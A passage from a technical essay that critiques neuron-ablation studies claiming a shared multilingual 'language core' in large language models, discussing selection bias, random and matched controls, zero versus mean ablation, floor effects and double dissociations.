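The zeros on the benchmarks confirm that the model's output was unusable, but they don't show what had happened to its math, its programming or its command of other languages. A model unable to write will fail any written test, and these tests also had limits of their own. Qin and colleagues used only the English problems from MGSM, a multilingual math benchmark. They didn't check the answers, but counted a response as mathematical reasoning if it contained at least two of six features, such as arithmetic signs or words like "therefore". For programming, they counted whether a response contained something that looked like code, whether or not it worked. The damaged Llama-3.3-70B answered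 simple questions with rows of backslashes, which would score zero on either test.

### What numerical precision can rule out

Qin and colleagues reject the objection that their critical neurons might be "merely scale outliers", based on a test of numerical precision. They ran three small models with 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, and the collapse was the same each time. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, perplexity rose from 18.2 to 1.73 million in all three formats.

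This test can detect rounding errors and overflow, where a number becomes too large for its format. For example, according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), activations in Google's Gemma-3 exceed the largest 16-bit number and turn into infinities, which a more precise format would fix. But a scale outlier is a number much larger than its neighbors. A value of 400 among values of 0.5 is 800 times as large in every format, and removing it changes the result of normalization by the same factor in each, so the outlier explanation predicts stable results across formats.

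Two further checks don't help either. Qin and colleagues report that masking changed the "RMSNorm values" by exactly zero in every layer. The size of the vectors is very unlikely to have stayed exactly the same while perplexity rose 90,000-fold, so they probably measured something that masking can't affect, such as the learned normalization weights. They also removed the normalization from one position at a time in Llama-3.2-1B, and the masked model remained broken, with perplexities between 67,000 and 3.8 million. But each removal left all the other normalizations in place and may itself have done harm.

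The researchers' most informative evidence on this point is in an appendix, where they present it as proof that complete masking is the most destructive intervention. Instead of removing the critical neurons of two models with 70 billion parameters, they multiplied their activations by different factors:

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
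| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 (masked) | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| −5 | 189 | 401 |

Halving the activations does little harm, so their exact values hardly matter. Reversing their sign does much less damage than removing them, about 1.5 nats in the Llama model compared with 13.5. If these neurons carried linguistic information, reversing them should do at least as much harm as removing them. A reversed activation has the same size as the original, so it contributes equally to the length of the vector, and normalization works roughly as before. The damage that remains shows that the sign matters too, but far less than the size.

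The direct test would be to set the critical neurons to their average activations at each position, as Sun, Chen and colleagues did with massive activations. If perplexity stayed near 5.5 in English, French and Chinese, the model would need only a constant from these neurons. If it rose by orders of magnitude, the model would need activations that vary with the text, and the case for a linguistic role would be much stronger.

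## What selection and control groups can show

The argument from collapse to a shared core has five steps:

1. Removing a set of units S ruins prediction in every language.
2. Removing the same number of other units does not.
3. So S does something special in every language.
4. What S does is process language.
5. So S is a substrate that all the languages share.

Researchers still rely on this argument. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) fine-tuned models separately on English, Chinese and French and zeroed the parameters important in all three. Perplexity rose by several orders of magnitude, which the paper takes as confirmation that these parameters are "critical for language processing".

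Steps 1 and 2 are sound as reports of what happened in the models and languages tested. Step 3 is the first doubtful step, because S may differ from other sets only in containing the units with the largest effects. The usual ways of choosing S make this likely, and a comparison with random units can't rule out that possibility.

### What an intersection selects

Suppose a unit's effect in each language is a general part, which is the same in every language, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A unit passes in a language if its effect exceeds 2, and S consists of the units that pass in all six languages. By construction, no unit in this example has a multilingual function.

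If $Z$ is the noise, a strong unit with a general effect of 3 passes in all six languages with probability

$$P(3 + Z > 2)^6 = 0.841^6 \approx 0.35$$

and a weak unit with a general effect of 1 does so with probability

$$P(1 + Z > 2)^6 = 0.159^6 \approx 0.000016$$

So the strong unit passes about 35% of the time and the weak one about 0.0016% of the time. If weak units are 100 times as common, we should expect these numbers:

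| | Strong units | Weak units | Share of strong units |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the whole model | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |
| Pass in all six languages | 355 | 1.6 | over 99% |
| Pass in English but not in all six | 487 | 15,864 | 3% |

The units differ only in strength, yet the average general effect is 2.99 in the shared set and 1.06 in the English set. This undercuts Chen and colleagues' assumption that shared and exclusive neurons should matter equally if their roles are alike.

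The sorting is even more thorough for extreme units. A unit with a general effect of 6 is in the shared set 99.98% of the time and among the English-exclusive units about once in 6,300 times. The shared set would therefore contain nearly every unit that could wreck the model by itself, which is enough to make removing that set far more destructive than removing the English-exclusive units.

The real test is stricter than the example, because a neuron must pass for 1,000 sentences in each language. If the noise were independent for every sentence, a neuron with a general effect of 5 would pass all the English sentences 26% of the time but all 6,000 sentences only 0.03% of the time. For a neuron with an effect of 6, the figures are 97% and 83%. Real noise is surely not independent, and some of the variation between languages must reflect real linguistic differences. The example does show that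 a gap between shared and exclusive neurons is not by itself evidence of a different function, but it doesn't explain why the gap is so much wider in newer models.

Selecting neurons that are active across tasks gives a similar result. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activity on a general-knowledge question, a math problem, a programming exercise and a grade-school problem in Chinese. They selected the neurons (here meaning rows and columns of weight matrices) that were among the most active in their part of the model on all four prompts, and zeroed the highest-ranked of these. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing 90 neurons reduced the scores on four benchmarks to zero and raised perplexity on web text from 11.8 to 522. When they repeated the search with other prompts of the same four kinds, the selected neurons overlapped by 97% on average.

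Ji and colleagues call these "keystone neurons" and describe them as a backbone for many capabilities. Researchers who used six languages instead of four tasks might have described a language-agnostic core. One of the prompts was in Chinese, so this selection could also have picked out a true multilingual core. It would help to know how much the neurons found by the two methods overlap in the same model.

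High activity can also carry information about a text. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) ranks neurons by a removal score like that of Zhao and colleagues, which for a single column of a weight matrix is the size of the column's output. The method lists the top 0.3% of neurons in each layer for every text, then chooses training documents whose lists resemble those of a target benchmark. Models trained on these documents scored 4.9 points higher on average than models trained on randomly chosen ones. A neuron on every text's list adds the same amount to every comparison, so the improvement must come from neurons that are on only some lists. An intersection discards those neurons and keeps the ones on every list, which may still vary in how active they are but can't distinguish one text from another by being in the set.

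### Random removal is a weak control

Suppose a model collapses only if it loses three particular neurons. A random 1% sample contains all three with probability $0.01^3$, or one in a million. A random 3% sample contains them about once in 37,000 draws, and a sample would need to include 79% of all neurons to have an even chance. Removing a small random sample will therefore almost always look harmless, whether the three neurons hold universal grammar or a constant that every input needs. It does show that losing 1% of neurons isn't enough by itself to ruin the model, but few people think it is.

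Repeating the random draw makes the comparison more informative. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) studied OpenCoder-1.5B, a model for programming code, and found the 5% of feed-forward neurons that respond most to each of 169 elements of Python. For 16 of these elements, he zeroed the selected neurons and measured the loss at positions where the grammar determines the next token. He did the same with 200 random sets of equal size. At the end of pretraining, zeroing the selected neurons raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing the average random set. For the "try" statement, the difference was 5.95 nats.

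The damage from the random sets has a long tail, so Wilam compares the selected neurons with the average random set and doesn't express the difference in standard deviations. We would expect a long tail if the model has a few indispensable neurons. Each random set contains 5% of the neurons, so about ten of the 200 sets would include any given indispensable neuron. An experimenter who draws only one random set will usually miss that neuron and report that random removal is harmless.

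*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* compares targeted and random removal on 100 examples with paired t-tests. These tests account for variation between texts, but testing one random set on many texts can't show how much the damage would vary between random sets.

### Controls matched on size

A matched control has the same number of units as S, in the same layers, with weights and activations of similar size. If removing S does much more damage than removing the matched control, size alone can't explain the difference. Chen and colleagues matched their random neurons only in number.

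Researchers working on other questions have used better controls. *DV-Lens* (2026) alters weight columns associated with particular concepts and compares them with random columns from the same layers that have nearly the same norm (vector length). Across 144 settings, altering the chosen columns succeeded 30.8% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the random columns, although the random columns were drawn only once.

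*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) matches its controls on activation, which matters more here. The study uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of learned features, to remove 26 features associated with self-correction in Llama-3.3-70B. Each of three control sets contains 26 random features, matched to the chosen ones on how often and how strongly they are active. Removing the chosen features greatly reduced self-correction, while removing the matched ones did not. This rules out the explanation that removing any 26 equally active features would have the same effect.

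Ji and colleagues come closer to this standard than the multilingual studies do. Removing random neurons from a single type of matrix did little harm in either of the two models they tested. Removing neurons with large weights did more harm. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it lowered the score on a set of math problems from 74.8% to 10.8% but raised perplexity only from 12.4 to 14.6, so large weights don't explain the collapse. But they selected the keystone neurons for their large activations, and none of the control sets match the keystone neurons in activation size.

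Sometimes no matched control set exists. In LLaMA-2-7B, one coordinate of the first token's vector is about 2,557, while a typical coordinate is about 0.2. A researcher could try to match the total amount removed rather than each unit. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) does this by adding random features to its control set until their combined contribution to the residual stream is as long as that of the target set. But if all the coordinates without massive activations in the LLaMA vector had the typical size, their combined length would be only about 13, which is too small to match even the total. A researcher can still keep the set S and change what replaces its activations.

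### Zero, mean and resampled values

Consider a unit's activation as the sum of its average and its deviation from that average on input $x$:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

A unit's activation on input $x$ can be written as $\mu + \delta(x)$, its average plus a part that depends on the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for attention heads that setting the activation to zero removes both parts, while setting it to its average removes only $\delta(x)$. Resampling replaces the activation with its value on another input, $\mu + \delta(x')$, so the unit keeps its usual range but carries information about the wrong text.

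Suppose a unit has an average activation of 400 and a standard deviation of 5. Zeroing it changes the activation by about 400, while replacing it with its mean changes it by about 5 and resampling changes it by about 7. If the average were zero and the variation the same, all three changes would be small. So zeroing makes a unit with a large average look important, even if its variation contributes nothing.

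*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model", since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zeroing even a component that is irrelevant to a task can give later layers unfamiliar inputs and so disrupt relevant components. That study tried to reduce a model to the parts that one task needs, and with zeroing, the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well.

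*The Hydra Effect* (2023) considers resampling probably the most principled method, because the replacement values, including any extreme ones, actually occur in the model. *Thinking Sparks!* still uses zeroing, partly because the versions of mean replacement it tried often barely distinguished between groups of attention heads. But it treats a large effect only as evidence that the heads are necessary "under complete removal".

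Where in the text a researcher intervenes also matters. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) leaves the first position alone, whether it inserts zeros, averages or the constant that keeps the loss lowest. Its reason is that the activation there doesn't depend on the text and so conveys no information about it. Many models have their massive activations at this position. Zeroing a parameter, as the Fudan group did, affects every position, including the first. So a simple test would be to zero the core region everywhere except at the first token and see whether all languages still collapse. (In LLaMA-2-7B, one would also have to spare the first period or line break.)

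Some experiments described as mean replacement are nearly the same as zeroing. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) replaces the selected units' activations with a single average over all units in all layers. In most of the models, this average is close to zero, and the results correlate almost perfectly with those of zeroing (0.988 or higher). In GPT-2, where the average is often clearly different from zero, the correlation is only 0.541. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) replaces weights with the average weight and finds that this shifts the model's predictions about as much as zeroing does, with a median difference of about 2%. This is expected, because the average weight is close to zero. To test whether a model needs only a constant from a unit, an experiment has to replace the unit's activation with that unit's own average, preferably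 calculated separately for each position.

The texts used to compute the average also matter. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that mean replacement and resampling preserve whatever is constant across the reference texts, which may include generic grammar processing. If the average comes only from well-formed English sentences, a unit that contributes something necessary to every English sentence will seem dispensable. It would be better to include other languages, programming code and random tokens.

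If S supplies a constant, the model should survive some of these replacements but not others:

| What replaces the activations of S | If S supplies a constant | If S processes the content of each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Collapse | Collapse |
| Each unit's own average | Little damage | Serious damage |
| Values from another sentence in the same language | Little damage | Serious damage |

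Zeroing is therefore the only replacement in the table that can't separate the two explanations, and the case for a shared core depends mostly on it. Studies of massive activations fit the middle column, since replacing those activations with their mean does no harm.

The keystone neurons fit the right-hand column better. Ji and colleagues replaced these neurons' activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with their average over a response, and in a separate test with their value at the first generated token. All four benchmark scores fell to zero in both tests. This is good evidence that a model can depend on a tiny set of neurons for something that varies from token to token, not just for constant values. It doesn't show that the varying part is linguistic, because the researchers chose neurons that were active on math and code as well as on general questions.

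It is also unclear how badly the replacement damaged the model, because the test includes only benchmark scores. Without its keystone neurons, Qwen3-8B also scored zero on all four benchmarks, but its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, an increase of 0.22 nats in loss. It could therefore still predict text almost as well as before. Llama may also still predict text well after mean replacement. Measuring its perplexity would settle this.

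### Compensation by other units

Other parts of a model can sometimes take over when a unit is removed, which *The Hydra Effect* calls self-repair. A unit that does important work in the intact model may therefore appear useless in an ablation. Removing random units as a control may also look harmless partly because the rest of the network compensates.

When compensation fails, the damage can be sudden. Qin and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for the capital of France and masked its three critical neurons one after another. The model gave "Paris" a probability of 74% with one neuron masked, 46% with two and 0.0005% with all three, at which point 30,697 other tokens ranked higher. The corresponding losses are 0.30, 0.78 and 12.2 nats.

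The last neuron removed seems to account for nearly all of the damage, but this is probably because of the order of removal. In the two smaller models where the researchers tested every combination, removing any single critical neuron did little harm. So the damage comes from removing the neurons together and can't be divided among them.

When S is large, removing random halves of it would show whether a few of its neurons cause the collapse. If the collapse depends on losing three particular neurons together, a random half contains all three about one time in eight, so most runs would do little harm and the rest would end in collapse. If the neurons in S contribute about equally, every half should do roughly the same damage. A few dozen runs would be enough to tell the two patterns apart, far fewer than testing S neuron by neuron would take.

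### Loss and dose

A single perplexity figure is of little use once a model has collapsed, because it can vary widely with the test text. Without its keystone neurons, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has a perplexity of 18,824 on web text but 561 on Wikipedia text, a difference of 3.5 nats in log perplexity. The intact model scores about 12.5 on both, and both collections are mainly in English. A similar gap between two languages would therefore not be enough to show that one depends more on the removed neurons.

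The change in loss is a better measure. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to study neurons whose activations differ between languages. Replacing the activations of Llama-3.1-8B's English neurons with their averages in other languages adds 1.47 nats to the loss on English Wikipedia text. Qin and colleagues use the logarithm of the perplexity ratio, which is the same measure in different units.

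It is more informative still to measure the damage at several doses, by removing more and more units or by scaling their activations down step by step. Ji and colleagues removed growing numbers of random neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The added loss below follows from their perplexities on web text, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%:

| Random neurons removed | Perplexity | Added loss (nats) | MMLU accuracy |
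|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.8 | 0 | 71.3% |
| 1,408 | 12.0 | 0.02 | 70.5% |
| 8,576 | 14.9 | 0.23 | 57.9% |
| 14,272 | 19.0 | 0.48 | 49.7% |
| 43,136 | 142 | 2.5 | 21.4% |
| 71,936 | 447 | 3.6 | 18.6% |
| 144,064 | 7,910 | 6.5 | 0% |

Removing the 90 keystone neurons added 3.8 nats, about as much as removing 75,000 random ones. This comparison describes their importance better than the fact that removing 90 random neurons does no harm. But collapse alone doesn't show that the removed neurons are a special set, because removing enough random neurons can damage the model even more. With 144,064 random neurons removed, the model scores zero on all four benchmarks, including the multilingual one.

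The shapes of the curves differ too. Damage from random removal builds up over tens of thousands of neurons, as expected if each contributes a little. Removing the critical neurons does almost all of its damage at the last step. Either process could produce the same final perplexity, so that number alone can't distinguish them.

Random removal also does more harm here than in the Fudan experiments, where zeroing a random 3% of LLaMA-2's parameters had little effect. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing roughly 3% of the neurons at random raised perplexity twelvefold. The experiments used different models, but they also removed different units. Zeroing scattered parameters removes a few weights from every neuron and changes its output little, whereas removing a row or column can disable a neuron completely. A random control should therefore remove the same kind of unit as the targeted ablation.

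The effects of a set of units are easiest to identify at the low end of the curve, where few have been removed. In the study of language-specific neurons, the damage is most concentrated on the intended language when the researchers remove only the highest-ranked neurons, and it spreads to other languages as they also remove lower-ranked ones. A similar test of a supposed shared core could start by removing just enough to raise the English loss by about 0.5 nats. The model would still work well enough to show whether Arabic, arithmetic and Python get worse at the same rate.

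## Whether the damage is specific to language

Studies of shared cores mostly test the damaged model on ordinary text. These tests can show that the model has lost its language ability, but not whether it has lost other abilities too. Before concluding that the removed units specifically process language, researchers would need to find another ability that the model keeps after the units are removed.

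### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have the same problem when they interpret brain damage. Suppose that after a stroke, a man can no longer follow a sentence but can still multiply. This is called a single dissociation, meaning that the damage impairs one ability and spares another. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute et al., 2025) cites several studies of people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, who could still calculate and reason. The brain may handle language and arithmetic in different places, but the same pattern could also appear if following a sentence were the more fragile ability, which any moderate damage would affect first.

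A double dissociation requires another patient with the opposite pattern. Suppose healthy people score 90 on both a grammar test and an arithmetic test. The man with the stroke scores 50 in grammar and 88 in arithmetic, and a woman with a different injury has the reverse scores. If both abilities drew on one resource and grammar needed more of it, anyone who had lost enough to score 50 in arithmetic should do at least as badly in grammar. She scores 88 in grammar, so grammar's greater fragility can't explain both cases.

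Showing a double dissociation in a language model would require removing two different sets of units, one at a time. Removing the supposed core should make the model fail at Arabic and English but still leave it able to continue a pattern of numbers. If some other set is removed instead, the model should fail at the number pattern but still handle both languages.

### The floor effect

Removing critical neurons reduces a model's scores on mathematics and programming to zero. These scores can't show where the model stored those abilities, because both could fail if the model lost something it needs to produce any answer. They also can't show whether one ability was damaged more than the other, since zero is the lowest possible score.

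Multiple-choice tests help a little because the model doesn't have to write anything, which is how the collapsed OLMo-7B could still answer most of its science questions. But the questions are still text, and AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand the input, so it will fail any task put into words. A neuropsychologist can give a patient with aphasia a page of sums or a set of pictures, but a pure language model accepts only tokens.

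### Tests that stay off the floor

However, the test tokens don't have to form sentences. A random string written out twice is a good test for a collapsed model because we know its difficulty in advance. If the tokens are drawn uniformly from LLaMA-2's vocabulary of 32,000, no model can average a loss below 10.4 nats on the first copy, while an intact model should come close to zero on the second. If the losses after ablation are 15 on the first copy and 14.8 on the second, the model has lost the ability to copy. If they are 15 and 1, it can still copy, even though its predictions on the first copy are worse than uniform guessing. Sums written in digits, such as "17 + 25 = 42", would test another non-linguistic skill, also without instructions to read.

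Partial ablation also keeps scores above the floor. But if it harmed the model's English more than its arithmetic, that would only be a single dissociation, which might arise because arithmetic is more robust to damage in general.

A third possibility is to use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from the model's activations. For example, researchers could give the damaged model "47 + 38 =" and train a probe to predict the answer from a middle layer. If the probe worked as well as it does on the intact model, the addition would have survived and only the output would be broken. Since both numbers are in the input, researchers would have to check that the probe doesn't do the sum itself. One reasonable check would be to run the same probe on an early layer, before the model has added the numbers.

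### Units that prefer sentences to non-words

AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed their method from brain imaging. Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its response to sentences with its response to strings of made-up words, such as "LUT REE UMLY LOND". The researchers gave each model 240 sentences and 240 such strings, all 12 words long, and recorded the residual stream after every layer at the last token. They counted each dimension in each layer as a separate unit, so Llama-3-8B has 131,072 units. The "language units" are the ones whose activation was most reliably higher for sentences than for the made-up strings, according to a t-test.

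Comparing sentences with non-words is a better way to look for language units than ranking units by the size of their values, because a value that is equally large for both cancels out. But the comparison affects only which dimensions are selected. A selected dimension may respond to sentences at the last token and also have a large constant value at the first. If the researchers zeroed the selected dimensions at every token, as is usual, they removed the constant along with the response.

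Researchers removed language units amounting to between 0.125% and 1% of all units in ten models with up to 13 billion parameters. As a control, they removed the same number of random units from the rest of the model, repeating the draw three times. Removing 0.125% of units as language units markedly lowered scores on two collections of grammar tests, SyntaxGym and BLiMP, and on GLUE, a set of broader language tasks. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units. With 1% removed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool", while nearly all the models with random units removed still wrote about the lazy dog.

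The damage was uneven within GLUE. Scores fell most on judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a review is positive. They fell much less on deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) and working out what a pronoun refers to (WNLI). The researchers suggest that these two tasks rely partly on other units. The models may also have been close to guessing on them from the start, which would have left the scores little room to fall. Either way, both tasks are about language, so their smaller drops can't show that the removed units are specific to it.

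The researchers measured how the language units respond to non-linguistic material, but did not test how the model handles such material with the units removed. The units were less active for equations, C++ code and random characters than for sentences, but this doesn't show that the model can read code without them.

They also looked for units specialized in demanding reasoning and in reasoning about other people's beliefs. In only three of ten models, removing the reasoning units harmed performance on hard math problems more than removing random units did. The corresponding result for beliefs appeared in four. Even in those models, showing a double dissociation would require testing grammar with the reasoning units removed and mathematics with the language units removed. The comparison with random units shows that the language units matter, but not that the damage is specific to language.

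### A double dissociation without collapse

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, August 2026) comes much closer to testing whether the damage is specific to language. The experiment used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "The keys on the table" (answer "are") and "The key on the table" (answer "is").

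To score a feed-forward neuron, they multiplied the difference between its activations on the two prompts by the gradient of the model's preference for the right answer:

$$\text{score}_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}})\,\nabla_i \mathcal{L}$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activation just before the answer and $\nabla_i \mathcal{L}$ is that gradient. A neuron scores highly if it registers the relevant difference and the answer depends on it. The researchers took the top 0.1% for each task and tested the model on every other task, replacing those neurons' activations with the ones they would have had on the alternative prompt. These are the average drops in accuracy, in percentage points:

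| Domain | Its own neurons disrupted, tested on its other tasks | Its own neurons disrupted, tested on other domains | Other domains' neurons disrupted, tested on this domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The top row is a double dissociation between language and everything else. No floor effect interferes, because the models still work: they start above 80% on average in every domain, where guessing would give 25%. Their writing fits the numbers too. Without the language neurons, the models reasoned mostly as before but made errors of grammar and word form. Without the physical reasoning neurons, they drew wrong conclusions in correct English. (The differences for social reasoning were not statistically significant.)

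This is good evidence that language models have units that matter to grammar and not to arithmetic. It may not support a shared core, because a neuron with the same enormous activation on both prompts scores zero, so the method leaves out units that are important regardless of the task. Removing the neurons it does find doesn't cause a collapse. When Han and colleagues set the language neurons of Qwen2.5-32B to zero, accuracy fell by 8.5 points on language tasks and 0.7 on the others. Qin and colleagues made Qwen2.5-72B, another of the six models, collapse by disabling three neurons. The units that matter specifically to grammar and the units whose removal causes a collapse seem to be different, although nobody appears to have compared the two lists.

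The language neurons also have a narrower role than their name suggests. Six of the eight language tasks test agreement and similar rules, such as choosing between "this" and "these". The social tasks consist of English sentences, so a model that couldn't process English would fail them. Removing the language neurons lowered scores in the other domains by only half a point on average, so the model must still have understood the questions and lost only part of its grammar.

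Some of the separation may come from the form of the prompts, because in most language tasks the model predicts the next word of a sentence, while in most of the others it answers a problem. When the researchers compare which neurons matter for which tasks, GPT-2 shows the same division between language and the rest, even though it can't solve the reasoning tasks. It doesn't show the divisions among the kinds of reasoning. However, the researchers checked that similar wording doesn't explain the overlap in neurons in the large models.

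The size of the removed set also matters. In Qwen2.5-32B, disrupting the top 0.05% of a task's neurons lowered scores by 15.0 points on tasks in the same domain and by 1.2 points on other tasks. Disrupting the top 5% lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6 points. So at 5%, the largest share that the Fudan group removed, disrupting neurons does substantial general damage even when they are chosen by a method designed to find specialized ones. The tasks are all in English, so the experiment doesn't show whether other languages use the same neurons.

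### Losing sight and losing speech

Models that describe pictures offer another way to separate language from something else. LLaVA-1.5 has a vision encoder, which turns a picture into vectors, a projector, which converts these into the format of the language model's token vectors, and a language model, which writes the description. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, first released in December 2025, masks neurons in each part. It measures perplexity along with the CLIP score, in which a separate model rates how well a description matches its picture. The paper treats a score below 22 as no better than chance. These are the results for pictures of cars:

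| Part of LLaVA-1.5 | Neurons masked | Perplexity | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.3 | 30.8 |
| Language model (down-projection) | 4 | 15,300 | 20.4 |
| Projector | 4,000 of 4,096 | 4.5 | 19.7 |
| Vision encoder | 18,500 of 98,304 | 4.1 | 19.2 |

Across ten kinds of object, the match fell to chance after damage to 17 to 30% of the vision encoder or 61 to 97% of the projector, and perplexity never rose much more than fivefold. A model with this damage is supposed to write fluently about the wrong thing, such as a cat when the picture shows a car.

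The dissociation goes only one way. Damage to the visual parts harms the match between image and description but largely spares the language, while damage to the language model harms both. The opposite case, a model that has lost its language but can still process images, is missing because the test can't detect it. The vision encoder runs before the language model, so masking neurons in the language model can't change the encoder's output. LLaVA's visual features were therefore intact when its CLIP score fell to 20.4, and the score fell because the description was worthless, which is a floor effect. A probe on the language model's middle layers could test whether information about the car still reaches them.

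*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* also reports an earlier stage of damage. As the researchers masked up to four neurons in the gate-projection, the CLIP score for cars fell from 31 to 21 while perplexity remained stable. When they masked a fifth, the model collapsed. They compare the earlier stage to expressive aphasia, in which a patient understands speech but struggles to produce it. However, masking the vision encoder also produces a low CLIP score with stable perplexity, and there they interpret the result as a failure of perception. The two cases can be distinguished only by the text, which contains non-words when the language model is damaged. Neither the CLIP score nor perplexity tests comprehension, so the claim that comprehension survives is a guess.

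A small set of neurons can be indispensable for vision as well as for language. In InstructBLIP, the other model in the study, a component called the Q-Former selects visual information for the language model. Masking 30 to 150 of the Q-Former's 9,216 neurons lowered the match to about chance, while perplexity only doubled or tripled. This result counts against reading the contrast between four neurons and 18,500 as a sign that language has a tiny core and vision doesn't.

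LLaVA's four neurons are output coordinates of the down-projection, two in the second layer and two in the 31st, and they are the same for all ten kinds of object. LLaVA's language model descends from LLaMA-2-7B, whose two largest massive activations appear in the second layer and remain nearly constant until layer 30. The four neurons therefore probably create the model's massive activations in the second layer and remove them in the 31st. The paper doesn't give the neurons' dimensions, which would settle the point. If so, LLaVA's "language core" is a mechanism that five random tokens can trigger in related models.

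### Linguistic competence and knowledge

In their 2023 paper on the core region, Zhao and colleagues at Fudan also argued that a language model stores its knowledge outside the linguistic region. They compared LLaMA-7B with two versions that other developers had trained further on Chinese, one on 30 billion tokens and one on 100 billion. Both versions were much better at Chinese, but they scored about the same as the original on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, and on two similar benchmarks. LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-13B, which had no extra Chinese training, beat the 100-billion-token version on all four benchmarks in the comparison. The researchers concluded that improving a model's language doesn't necessarily add knowledge, and that the two might have separate regions.

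The first half of this conclusion is reasonable. The second doesn't follow, because the comparison didn't involve removing any region of these models. Two abilities can improve at different rates even if they use the same parameters. A hundred billion tokens of Chinese may be enough for a model to learn to write fluently but too few for it to learn chemistry. C-Eval is also a multiple-choice test with four options, and a 7B model from early 2023 probably scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. On a test that hard, some gain in knowledge could easily go unnoticed.

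LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-13B show the opposite pattern, with more knowledge but no special training in Chinese, so together the comparisons resemble a double dissociation. But the models also differ in size and amount of general training, and both differences probably improved their Chinese too. The comparisons show that knowledge and fluency can vary separately between models, but not that they are located in different parts of a single model.

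When Zhao and colleagues damaged the core region, they measured only perplexity. Their retraining experiment suggests that knowledge of the world lies outside the region, as the claim requires, but also that most linguistic knowledge does.

### Code, and an experiment nobody seems to have run

Code seems a natural comparison because it has strict rules but isn't a human language. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched Llama-3.1-8B and CodeLlama-7B for neurons specific to English or to one of eleven programming languages. They used the entropy method from *Language-Specific Neurons* and zeroed about 400 neurons per language. Removing the English neurons raised perplexity on English but did little harm to code. In Llama-3.1, the neurons for most programming languages were also selective, but those for C# and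 Java were hard to separate from the rest. In CodeLlama, only English had clearly selective neurons, and the programming languages seemed to share theirs.

According to Kargaran and colleagues, it is difficult to find neurons that are necessary for English but not for other human languages, but possible to find neurons that are necessary for English but not for code. If removing this second group also harmed French and Arabic, its neurons would be good candidates for a shared core that serves human languages in particular. The study did not test this because it included no other human language. It also provides no evidence about neurons that both English and code depend on, because the entropy method excludes shared neurons.

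Programming languages show a pattern similar to the one in human languages. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) reports neurons specialized in single programming languages and a separate set of "universal neurons" critical for generating code in general. A researcher who tested only programming languages, or only human languages, might take the shared neurons for a core specific to that kind of language. Removing the same neurons and testing both kinds would show whether they are specific to programming, to human language, or to neither.

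Code is not free of language, though. Kargaran and colleagues asked CodeLlama to translate a loop from Java into Rust and applied the model's final matrix to its middle layers to see which tokens those layers favored. They found words such as "range" and "until", which are keywords in neither Java nor Rust but occur in English and in other programming languages. Across many translations, English words were the most common in the middle layers. A damaged model that fails at code may therefore have lost something linguistic, so only success at code would be clearly informative. Digits and repeated random tokens make cleaner tests for this reason.

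No published study seems to have applied such tests to a set of units whose removal causes collapse in every language. The nearest evidence is indirect. Random tokens can trigger massive activations, and some image models also depend on them. The experiment would take little work. The papers describe how to find Zhang and colleagues' core region, Qin and colleagues' critical neurons and Chen and colleagues' shared neurons, and measuring the loss on a few hundred repeated random strings takes minutes on a seven-billion-parameter model.

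## Evidence for shared multilingual processing without collapse

Experiments can test for shared processing by changing one thing, such as the word a model is translating or the tense of a sentence, while leaving the rest of the model's behavior largely intact. If a change derived from one language has the matching effect in another, general damage can't explain it. Making the model collapse is a poorer test, because a model that can no longer do anything has lost its shared processing too.

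### Moving a concept between languages

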